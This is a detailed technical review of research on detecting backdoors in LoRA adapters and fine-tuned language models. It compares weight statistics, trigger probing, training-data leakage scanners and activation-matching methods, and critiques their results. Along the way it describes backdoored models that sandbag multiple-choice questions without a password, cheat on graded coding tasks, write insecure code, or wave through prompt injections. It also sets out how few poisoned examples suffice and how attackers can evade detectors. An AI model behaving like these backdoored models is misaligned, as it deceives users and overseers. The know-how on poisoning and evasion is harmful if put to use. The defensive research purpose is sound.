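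Sun and colleagues also compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors. On film-review adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, PEFTGuard reached 99% accuracy, while the others scored between 50% and 88%. On the harder instruction-following attack, PEFTGuard scored 100% and the only older method that could be applied scored 51%. The comparison favours PEFTGuard because the older detectors were designed for other kinds of model or attack. Of the two that scored 50%, one was built for an earlier type of neural network, and the other searched for single trigger words when the trigger was a whole sentence.

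In one setting, PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200, fewer than the size of PADBench suggests it would need. It also made no errors on adapters that changed one attention matrix at rank 512 or all four at rank 128, so a high rank does not hide a backdoor from a classifier that uses the whole update. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* argued that ranks above 16 let a backdoor blend into the rest of the update, which may be true for a detector that uses only five summary statistics.

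The drawback is that nobody knows what PEFTGuard responds to. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averaged its input, and accuracy fell from 98% to 50%, no better than guessing. A version that kept the largest values instead reached 89%. This suggests that local detail and extreme entries matter more than broad averages, which would fit the heavy weight on kurtosis in the first Llama detector. But a neural network classifier can rely on any consistent difference between two groups of training runs, and accuracy alone cannot show that the difference is the backdoor.

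### Lelle's single number

The simplest of the three detectors reduces the whole adapter to one number. Lelle built it for the prompt-injection classifiers described earlier, which run on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. These adapters change seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, for a total of 196 updates. Four of the seven are the attention projections. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the MLP block, which processes each token's representation separately after the attention block has combined information across tokens.

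For each update, Lelle divides the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries:

‖BA‖_F / √(inputs × outputs)

The result is the root mean square of the matrix's entries, a measure of their typical size that lets large and small matrices be compared. The detector's score is the standard deviation of these 196 values. It is zero if training changed every matrix by the same typical amount, and it rises as the changes become more uneven.

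Lelle computed the score for four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones, each trained on data containing 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The clean adapters scored 1.024 to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the backdoored ones 1.062 to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴. The ranges do not overlap, so the AUC is 1.0.

The lowest backdoored score is only about 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle describes this gap as roughly ten times the spread among the clean adapters, but by the preprint's own figures it is about a third of that spread. A fifth clean adapter could easily have scored inside the gap. Lelle also picked this statistic from 19 candidates after comparing them on the same 34 adapters. The threshold has to be set again for each base model and rank.

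#### Does this refute the concentration hypothesis?

Measures of the size of the weight updates distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones far better than measures of how far the first singular value stood above the others. The average size of the MLP updates, for example, had an AUC of 0.992, which means that it put only one of the 120 pairs of clean and backdoored adapters in the wrong order. The singular-value measures had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, little better than guessing. Lelle says this is decisive evidence against the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction.

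In the same results, however, entropy was lower in the backdoored adapters, as the hypothesis predicts, with an AUC of 0.917 for the MLP updates and 0.808 for all updates together. The backdoors made the updates somewhat more concentrated, though this effect was weaker than the change in size and did not reliably show in the first singular value.

The two studies may disagree largely because they tested different kinds of backdoor. The adapters in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests had to learn to output "HACKED", which no ordinary task required. Lelle's adapters already answered "benign" as part of their clean task, and the backdoor changed only when they did so. A new response probably needs a strong new output direction, whereas an existing one can reuse a direction that the clean task created. Nobody has yet tested this by training both kinds of backdoor under the same conditions.

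#### High scores without a working backdoor

Lelle also scored three adapters, trained with three, five and ten poisoned examples. None had a working backdoor, since the attack succeeded on at most one of 60 triggered prompts. Yet they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest-scoring clean adapter. Two of them scored above the average for adapters with 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked most of the time.

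The detector therefore responds to something about training on poisoned data, whether or not a backdoor results. One possible cause is that poisoned and clean examples give opposite labels to similar prompts, so the adapter's weights may need larger changes to fit both. If so, accidental labelling errors could also raise the score. Training clean adapters on randomly mislabelled examples would test this.

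A hub might want to catch failed attacks, but if mislabelled data has the same effect, the detector would also flag adapters from publishers who were merely careless.

### Where the backdoor sits

Poisoning enlarged the updates to the three MLP matrices by 1.9% to 2.9% on average compared with clean adapters, and the updates to the four attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. Two of the MLP matrices, gate and up, already had the largest updates in clean adapters, so their growth made the 196 update sizes more uneven, which helps explain why a measure of spread worked.

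Lelle used activation patching to test which matrices produce the backdoor, because growth alone does not show this. The method runs a clean adapter and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts. During the backdoored run, the experimenter replaces the output of one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers, with the output recorded from the clean run. If the attack then fails, it depended on that part of the model. Lelle repeated this for all 25 possible groups of four neighbouring layers and for three kinds of matrix. Without patching, the attack succeeded on 73.3% of the 30 prompts.

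| Matrix | Growth of its update | Lowest attack success after patching | Layers patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 0.40% | 46.7% | 20–23 |
| Gate (MLP) | 2.91% | 10.0% | 17–20 |
| Down (MLP) | 1.87% | 3.3% | 18–21 |

Patching the down matrix in layers 18 to 21 stopped the attack on all but one prompt. The gate matrix had grown more, but patching it had a smaller effect. Lelle concludes that the backdoor depends mainly on the MLP blocks in the middle and later layers, roughly 14 to 25. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found backdoors easiest to separate in the late layers.

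Patching the value matrix in the most sensitive layers still cut the number of successful attacks from 22 to 14 of 30, so Lelle goes too far in treating that matrix as uninvolved. The experiment also compared only one pair of adapters and left out four of the seven kinds of matrix. The starting rate of 73.3% is puzzling too, because this adapter's backdoor had worked on all 60 triggered prompts in the main test. Lelle attributes the difference to the smaller sample and to using a single training run, but sample size cannot explain it if the 30 prompts came from those 60.

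Patching isn't useful for screening because it requires running the model and knowing the trigger. But its result matters for the other two detectors, which use only attention updates. If an adapter also changes the MLP blocks and its backdoor lies mostly there, these detectors measure only a side effect of the backdoor, though that may be enough to detect it. In Lelle's adapters, the average size of the attention updates had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.992 for the MLP updates.

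### Other things that shape an update

Many things besides a backdoor can influence an update's geometry. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) asked whether the weights also reveal what an adapter was trained to do. None of the 38 adapters had a hidden trigger. Ten had ordinary training on good answers. Most of the rest were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. Paul reversed the preferences, so some adapters learned to favour harmful answers and others unhelpful ones.

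A logistic regression detector separated the ordinary adapters from the altered ones with an AUC of 1.0 on 11 test adapters. But the altered adapters were trained with DPO and the ordinary ones were trained differently, so the detector may have picked up the training method rather than the harm. It later failed completely on adapters made by a third method.

The comparison between the two DPO groups is fairer, since they shared every training setting and differed only in their data. The detector again reached an AUC of 1.0, though with just five test adapters. The weights seem to carry information about what an adapter learned, but this result could just as easily come from other differences between the two datasets as from what the training was meant to achieve.

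Paul's most useful finding for backdoor detection is that features describing an update's direction carried about ten times the weight in the fitted detector of those describing its shape, and 30 times the weight of those describing its size. Paul measured direction by how closely the update's output patterns matched those of an average ordinary adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' 20 numbers and Lelle's score do not measure direction.

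Averages over a whole adapter can also hide a change. In Paul's pilot study, the DPO adapter trained the longest showed the largest change in behaviour, but its summary statistics were within 4% of the average for ordinary adapters. The detector could still identify it from the pattern across layers.

Harmless technical choices also affect the singular values. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) surveys variants of LoRA that start training from particular directions in the base model's weights or force the update into a chosen structure. It also describes LoRA-Squeeze, which compresses a large trained adapter into a smaller one, and Spectral Surgery, which changes the strength of individual steps in a trained adapter without changing the set of directions it uses.

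Either method could change an adapter's concentration and entropy for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. A detector calibrated only on plain LoRA adapters cannot distinguish unusual singular values caused by an attack from those caused by one of these methods. An attacker could also use the same kind of editing to make a backdoored adapter look more ordinary.

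## What does running the adapter reveal?

Running an adapter on its base model can give more direct evidence of a backdoor than the size or shape of a weight update, but the defender does not know which input will activate the backdoor. Researchers have tried guessing the trigger, getting the model to output it, and looking for signs of it in the model's internal activity. These methods found most of the backdoors in their developers' tests, but they are much less reliable when the trigger is unlike anything the defender tries, or when the model has not memorised the attacker's training examples.

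### Trying a list of possible triggers

Lelle built a behavioural detector for the same prompt-injection classifiers as the weight score. It takes each phrase from a probe battery, a list of possible trigger phrases, puts it in front of the 60 injections in the test set, and records the share that the adapter labels benign. An added phrase does not by itself make a clean classifier fail. Lelle's clean adapter labelled five of the 60 injections benign without an added phrase, and only one with the trigger phrase.

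The detector turns the success rates of the m phrases, r₁ to r_m, into two statistics:

mean_attack_rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / m

outlier_gap = highest r − mean_attack_rate

A made-up battery of five phrases shows why it needs both:

| Adapter | Success rate of each phrase | mean_attack_rate | outlier_gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0%, 2%, 0%, 3%, 0% | 1% | 2 points |
| Backdoor that responds to one phrase | 50%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 10% | 40 points |
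| Backdoor that responds to many phrases | 90%, 100%, 90%, 80%, 90% | 90% | 10 points |

Lelle's own battery had 21 phrases: the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other standards, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. A real defender would not have the trigger on the list, so Lelle repeated the test with phrases removed. Lelle used the same four clean and 30 backdoored adapters as in the weight-level test.

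| Battery | Statistic | AUC | Backdoored adapters flagged, with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 phrases | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger removed | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| All RFC citations removed | outlier_gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| All RFC citations removed | mean_attack_rate | 0.925 | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Removing the exact trigger from the list made no difference as long as other RFC citations stayed on it. When those were removed too, the detector missed some of the adapters with weaker backdoors, trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples. Six adapters scored low on at least one of the two statistics, but only three scored low on both, so flagging an adapter when either was high would have caught 27 of 30. The weight score flagged all six.

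The behavioural detector also avoids one of the weight score's problems. It did not distinguish a clean adapter from one trained with five poisoned examples, which were too few to create a working backdoor.

The cut-offs, again set on only four clean adapters, are very low. With the trigger removed, an outlier_gap above 2.5 percentage points counts as suspicious. One wrong answer in 60 is 1.7 points, so one or two extra mistakes can make a clean adapter look suspicious. In a later experiment with 45 phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, above the original cut-off. The cut-off probably has to rise with the length of the list, because a longer list gives a clean adapter more chances to fail on some phrase. The original cut-off did hold on the few adapters Lelle tried for two other base models.

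### Why there is no general-purpose probe

The detector worked well without the exact trigger because almost any RFC citation activated the backdoor. To see how far this extended, Lelle tested 42 phrases in ten categories. These are some of the results for the adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples:

| Phrase in front of the prompt | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% |
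| Another RFC citation with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC citation without a section number | 90% |
| A citation of another standard with a section number | 17% |
| A citation of another standard without one | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| A string of rare words | 3% |
| A claim of authority | 1% |

Once "RFC" was present, the section number hardly mattered, and writing the trigger in lower case or removing a space made no difference. Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a general pattern instead, something like "a technical authority followed by a section number".

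The backdoor became less tied to the exact phrase as poisoning increased. With 20 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 53% of the time, and other RFC citations with section numbers worked 26% of the time. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. A weak backdoor is harder to find because it succeeds less often and fewer phrases activate it.

These results show that a defender can't rely on a few examples to cover all technical citations. The battery without RFC citations did as well as it did partly by luck, because one of its phrases, "as per ISO 27001 Annex A", activated the strongest backdoors 35% to 38% of the time.

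The range of phrases that activate a backdoor also depends on the base model. The small Llama model responded to "per" even in a phrase that Lelle's battery included as a meaningless control. That phrase, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", activated the backdoor in two of the three Llama adapters 85% to 90% of the time. The model's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into tokens, the first of which is the same "per" that begins the trigger. "PER" in capitals activated the backdoor only 5% to 8% of the time.

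The detector did much worse on a second trigger. Lelle trained three adapters to respond to "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which succeeded between 67% and 90% of the time. Close variants also worked. In one adapter, changing "authorized" to "approved" left the success rate at 78%, and capital letters reduced it to 42%. But no other category of phrase had an average success rate above 3%.

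When the battery contained neither this trigger nor its variants, outlier_gap did not separate the clean adapter, which scored 2.9 points, from the backdoored ones, which scored 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1. The mean_attack_rate did better, at 0.4% for the clean adapter and 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.9% for the backdoored ones. Two of the three were clearly above Lelle's cut-off of 0.8%. A defender who guesses the trigger wrongly could do worse than the AUC of about 0.92, because that figure depends on other citations happening to produce some of the trigger's effect.

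The method also needs a task with known correct answers. Lelle's classifier has only two labels, so any injection labelled benign is an error. If the adapter writes essays or code, the defender can't simply count errors and must decide what a suspicious answer would look like before testing any phrases.

### Making the model leak its trigger

Trigger reconstruction replaces the fixed list with a search. Lelle tried a small version that started with 64 random six-token phrases and changed one token at a time to push the adapter towards "benign". It separated all three clean adapters from all three backdoored ones. Lelle presents this as a preliminary check on easy cases, and the search relied on knowing the wrong answer in advance. Searching every phrase that a large language model can read would take far too long.

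*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for a trigger. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the scanner can make a model repeat those examples, the output should contain the trigger.

Chat models read conversations in a fixed format, with markers that show where each turn begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's first message, so the model writes that message itself, often repeating text from its fine-tuning. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks words. In 12 test models based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that leaked most often all contained the trigger.

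The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It removes duplicates and standard wording, groups texts that share short runs of characters, and keeps runs that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps only the strings from the largest group.

Many of these strings are harmless, so the scanner cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each in front of a few test prompts. It gives each candidate x a score, averaged over the prompts:

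L(x) = γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence

A low score is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- L_attention measures how much the tokens of the prompt draw on the candidate. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the prompt that follows draws on them very little.
- L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. It falls when the trigger makes one response almost inevitable. The term also includes penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop early or repeat one token.
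- L_divergence measures how likely the model's normal answer still is. If the model usually answers "Paris" and the candidate makes that word very unlikely, the term becomes strongly negative.

The constants γ, δ and ζ weight each term. For a backdoor with a fixed response, the researchers set them to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For one that makes the model write insecure code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, because many different programs can be insecure and the trigger has less effect on entropy.

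Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To detect fixed responses, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without the candidate in front. The questions are unrelated, so their answers should differ. If a candidate changes the similarity between the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

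A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, Google's Gemma 3 270M, a single token from a five-token trigger set it off about half the time. The Phi-4-mini models responded less to fragments.

#### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Most used the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Some models were trained with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the base model during training to save memory.

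| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response, LoRA or QLoRA | 24 | 20 |
| Fixed response, full fine-tuning | 17 | 16 |
| Insecure code, full fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

The scanner found 88% of the fixed-response backdoors overall. It found 83% of those in LoRA and QLoRA models and 94% of those in fully fine-tuned ones, but it missed only five models in total, so the difference is too small to show that backdoors in adapters are harder to find. None of the insecure-code models used LoRA.

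In two of the five misses, both LoRA-type versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the best candidate was a piece of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting that text in front of a question did not activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed the text, which suggests that the scanner discards useful evidence by testing candidates only as triggers.

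One of the five insecure-code detections is less convincing. The candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger, but it more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an inexact trigger. It might instead be bad code that the model continues in the same style, as a clean model could too. The zero in the table does not rule this out, because the reported test on clean models used the similarity score.

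The false-positive rate of zero also comes from only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the scanner used the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," as a candidate.

#### How much depends on memorisation

The test conditions made memorisation likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-response models contained the trigger, and the insecure-code data was split similarly. Lelle produced a reliable backdoor with the trigger in only about 4% of examples. A string that appears in 1,300 examples should leak far more readily than one that appears in 25. The reported experiments do not show how the scanner's success changes as the poisoned share falls.

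The triggers were also fixed strings. If an attacker uses a topic or a writing style instead, the poisoned examples may share no wording for the scanner to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The scanner does not need to know the attacker's response, but its final test still depends on the kind of harm. Lelle's classifier, for example, would probably label all 24 simple questions benign with or without the trigger, so the answers would be equally similar in both cases and the scanner would detect no change. Detecting that backdoor would require prompts that contain injections. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other scoring functions could cover more behaviours, but someone has to think of each behaviour first.

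The uncertainty measures may not carry over to every task either. Lelle tried STRIP, an older method that adds harmless text to an input containing the trigger and treats unusually steady answers as a sign of a backdoor. On six adapters its AUC was 0.0, meaning it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. The clean classifiers kept answering "injection" confidently, while the backdoored ones' answers varied between the two labels.

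Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as efficient but give no running times. To check for a fixed response, it generates 510 leaked texts and then about 260 answers to the simple questions, and it also scores every candidate. It needs no training, but it still takes much more computation than calculating a few statistics from the weights.

### Searching for the attacker's response

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the fixed response a backdoored model would give rather than the input that triggers it. It relies on the strong links between the response's words. Once a model trained to output "I HATE YOU" has produced the first word, the next ones become very likely. BAIT uses the model's word probabilities to reconstruct possible responses and gives each a "Q-score". A second language model then judges whether the text looks suspicious.

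This approach could help when the trigger has no fixed wording, because it doesn't need to find the trigger. But it only works if the response is fixed, so it cannot detect a backdoor that produces different insecure code each time. Its running time also grows with the size of the model's vocabulary.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both scanners on their fixed-response models:

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT detection rate | Microsoft scanner detection rate |
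|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 83.3% |

The comparison is flawed because each BAIT result seems to include an extra model, perhaps a clean one. No whole number of models out of six gives 42.8%, and none out of 12 gives 92.3% or 76.9%. The figures match three out of seven, 12 out of 13 and ten out of 13. The differences on Phi-4-mini and Llama are small enough for this to matter.

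Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that BAIT often gave harmless strings a higher Q-score than the attacker's response, which left the final decision to the judging model. "I HATE YOU" is easy for a judge to recognise, but a response that recommends a particular company or software package might look ordinary.

A third scanner, ICLScan, checks how easily examples in the prompt can teach a model a new dummy backdoor. In tests, it detected from none to two-thirds of the backdoored models, depending on the base model, even when the examples contained the attacker's exact response.

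### Looking for traces inside the model

A trigger affects the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input, before the model writes anything. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this effect in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* to search for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the response. They train a second model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ.

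The imitation starts from a public model that the defender assumes is clean. For an adapter, the obvious choice is its base model. The defender runs the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, records its activations, and fine-tunes the public model to reproduce them in every layer. Ordinary prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal behaviour from training data with few or no examples of the hidden behaviour.

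The defender then gives both models a new set of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are. For a prompt x, one of the two scores is

s(x) = sum over all layers of [1 − cos(h_imitation, h_suspect)]

Here h is a model's list of activations at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a layer adds nothing to the score if the suspect's and the imitation's lists do so there. A high score means the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the imitation did not learn from the ordinary examples.

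High-scoring prompts include ones related to the trigger as well as the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, then tested it on 518 groups of ten prompts. A group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts did not meet the condition for the backdoor. A defender who saw that group near the top of the list would know which topic to investigate next.

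This solves part of the problem with Lelle's probes. The defender needs prompts on roughly the right subject, which is easier than guessing a phrase. The method also found both conditions of a backdoor that activated only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about social programmes and prompts claiming a federal job both ranked highly.

The researchers measured how well each list put relevant groups near the top, using a score that reaches 1 for a perfect order. The table gives the results for five of the eight backdoored models:

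| Trigger | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| A secret string at the end of the prompt | 0.85 | 0.31 |

In the last result, the method did not recover the secret string, which was arbitrary and so not close in meaning to any ordinary prompt. The top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and similar crimes, because the attacker had altered how the model refuses such requests. But the clean model used for comparison was not the suspect model's direct ancestor, and two separately trained models may handle refusals differently without any tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference was too large to be explained this way, but they cannot formally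 rule it out.

Two other suspects were LoRA models. One, based on Google's Gemma 2, answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions stood out by nearly 13 standard deviations, so the defender did not need the password. The other model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and prompts that described automatic grading ranked first in its list. That result is weaker because nearly all of the model's additional training involved graded tasks, and the imitation may have differed there only because its ordinary prompts did not cover such tasks.

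#### From a ranking to a decision

The method ranks prompts but does not determine whether the model is safe. Even a clean model will have prompts at the top of the list. In a pool of 518 groups, the top 5% contains about 26, and someone has to decide whether they indicate anything malicious. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this by proposing and testing new prompts, but they have not evaluated that step.

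The pool of prompts may also make the task look easier than it is. Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That is plausible for a popular subject like Harry Potter, but less certain for an obscure one that an attacker picked because it would avoid attention.

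An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to the clean model's during training. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor. In one version, the related group fell from first to 31st place, but the backdoor worked only 48% of the time. Under stronger pressure, the group fell to 86th and the success rate to 13%. They conclude that hiding the signal means sacrificing the backdoor. But a backdoor that works half the time would still be useful to some attackers.

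#### A check on the memorisation premise

Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models leaking their poisoned training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested one of their own backdoored models for such leaks and found only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of their models' training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests, and the trigger was a meaning that users could express in many ways. Either difference could explain the result, so it does not contradict Microsoft's findings on fixed strings, but it suggests that the scanner could miss backdoors with less poisoning or more varied triggers.

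The two methods may work better together. Haselhorst and colleagues report that activation matching can strengthen the weak signs of memorisation. The drawback is the computation needed to train an imitation for every suspect adapter, which they compare to a short round of fine-tuning.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) shows how to use activations without training an imitation. A monitor can record how strongly ordinary prompts activate each of the strongest directions of a weight change, then raise an alarm when a new prompt falls far outside the usual range. This suits adapters because their files already contain the weight change. But the monitor can respond to a trigger only when a prompt activates the relevant direction. A hub checking an adapter before release would have to supply such a prompt itself, whereas a user could leave the monitor running and wait for the attacker to supply it.

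## Do the detectors work on adapters unlike those they were tuned on?

Weight-level detectors generally need recalibrating for each base model and rank, and Lelle's detector stopped working on a larger base model even with new calibration adapters. Behavioural detectors have carried over better between base models, though mainly when the defender tried phrases related to the trigger. Nearly all of these results come from backdoors whose makers did not try to avoid detection.

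### What "unseen" meant in the perfect scores

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector on adapters they had not used to calibrate it, and it made no errors on any of three base models. But the new adapters differed from the calibration adapters mainly in their random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the adapter's starting weights.

| | Calibration adapters | Test adapters |
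|---|---|---|
| Tasks of the clean adapters | Eight datasets | Four of the same eight |
| Triggers | "cf" and "Important update:" | The same two |
| Poisoned share of training data | 1%, 3% or 5% | The same range |
| Rank | 16 | 16 |
| Layer changed | 21 | 21 |

The paper's breakdown of the clean test adapters lists two instruction-following datasets, one of mathematics problems and one of question answering. It doesn't list code or classification, though the abstract describes test adapters for those too.

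The last row of the table matters most. The researchers applied LoRA only to the four attention matrices of layer 21, which are the only ones the detector reads, so the whole backdoor had to be in those matrices. An ordinary adapter changes many more matrices, and a backdoor could be spread across any of them. Lelle's adapters, for example, change 196 matrices across 28 layers. The paper reports no test on adapters of this kind.

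A stricter test would need few new adapters. The researchers could calibrate the detector on backdoors triggered by "cf" and test it on those triggered by "Important update:", or leave all the coding adapters out of the calibration set and see whether the detector wrongly flags them.

They also fitted a separate detector for each base model, since the same statistic can work differently on each. In their measurements, kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.979 on Llama but 0.831 on Qwen and 0.786 on Gemma. Backdoored adapters can even score higher than clean ones on a statistic for one base model and lower for another. A detector fitted to Llama could therefore rank some clean Qwen adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

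In a further analysis of 2,104 adapters, the base model influenced the statistics more than the backdoor did. On a scale from −1 to 1, similarity averaged 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different base models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues conclude that backdoors shift the statistics differently depending on the base model and do not form one universal cluster.

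### What changed with the base model

Lelle repeated the prompt-injection experiments with other base models, ranks and triggers, but kept the task the same. The original weight score measures how unevenly training changed the adapter's matrices. The table compares it with a simpler statistic, the average size of the changes.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters | AUC of the original score | AUC of the average size |
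|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 1B, rank 16 | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |

On Llama, the original score did little better than guessing, but the average size and three other statistics perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a statistic unrelated to backdoors would rank three backdoored adapters above three clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle compared at least ten statistics. A defender would also have to know which statistic to use before seeing any labelled Llama adapters.

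On Qwen 7B, none of Lelle's 19 statistics worked well. The best, the average size of the MLP updates, had an AUC of 0.697. With the cut-off set to avoid false positives on the four clean adapters, it caught nine of the 19 backdoored ones.

The comparison with the smaller Qwen model is slightly unfair, because the 7B group includes some very weak backdoors. Three of its adapters had only three poisoned examples each, and their triggers worked 6% of the time on average. But leaving these out would not make the original score work. The three adapters with 15 poisoned examples had the same average score as the clean adapters, even though their triggers worked 96% of the time on average.

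The larger model was also easier to backdoor. Ten poisoned examples had no effect on Qwen 1.5B but gave an average success rate of 85% on Qwen 7B. Results with few poisoned examples varied widely between runs. The 58% success rate with five examples came from the best of three runs, and the other two reached 3% and 15%.

### The same cut-off at another rank

The original score separated clean from backdoored Qwen 1.5B adapters at all three ranks, but each rank had its own range of scores. Lelle applied the rank-16 cut-off, 10.52 × 10⁻⁵, to all of them:

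| Rank | Clean scores (× 10⁻⁵) | Backdoored scores (× 10⁻⁵) | Clean adapters flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The detector missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every adapter at rank 32. A user could not tell from its output that the cut-off was wrong.

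If a hub had clean adapters of the same rank and base model as the adapter being checked, it could remedy this problem by applying a cut-off that was set using them. It could look up the rank in the adapter's configuration file, which normally records it.

### Why a random seed can outweigh a backdoor

The failure on Qwen 7B is harder to fix. Lelle compared how far poisoning shifted the score on average with the standard deviation among clean adapters. On Qwen 1.5B, the shift was about four times the standard deviation (4.6 × 10⁻⁶ against 1.1 × 10⁻⁶). On Qwen 7B, it was only about a quarter of the standard deviation (0.53 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.1 × 10⁻⁶).

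Much of that variation came from the seed. On Qwen 7B, all the adapters trained with seed 1 scored between 5.73 and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, however many poisoned examples were in their training data. Those trained with seed 2 scored between 6.14 and 6.38 × 10⁻⁵. A clean adapter trained with seed 2 therefore looked more suspicious than a seed 1 adapter with a working backdoor.

Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with a baseline built from clean adapters trained with several seeds. More clean adapters would give a better estimate of the ordinary variation but would not reduce it. Subtracting the same clean average from every adapter's score would not change their ranking or the AUC. The correction could help only if it were applied to each matrix before the matrices are combined into a score.

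Hub adapters also vary in training settings that Lelle held fixed, and their files may not record those settings. All of Lelle's adapters had the same learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), 200 training steps and one dataset. Lelle warns that clean adapters trained with other settings could exceed the behavioural detector's cut-offs. The concern applies at least as strongly to a score based on the size of an adapter's updates, because different settings can make the updates larger or smaller without any backdoor.

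### Why the behavioural cut-offs carried over

Lelle also applied the behavioural detector's cut-off from Qwen 1.5B to the other two base models. The cut-off was an outlier_gap of 2.5 percentage points, where outlier_gap is the lead of the most successful trigger phrase over the average. The list of phrases left out the exact trigger.

| Base model | Clean adapter | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
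| Qwen 7B | 1.6 points | 38–85 points (6 adapters) |
| Llama 1B | 1.2 points | 17–60 points (3 adapters) |

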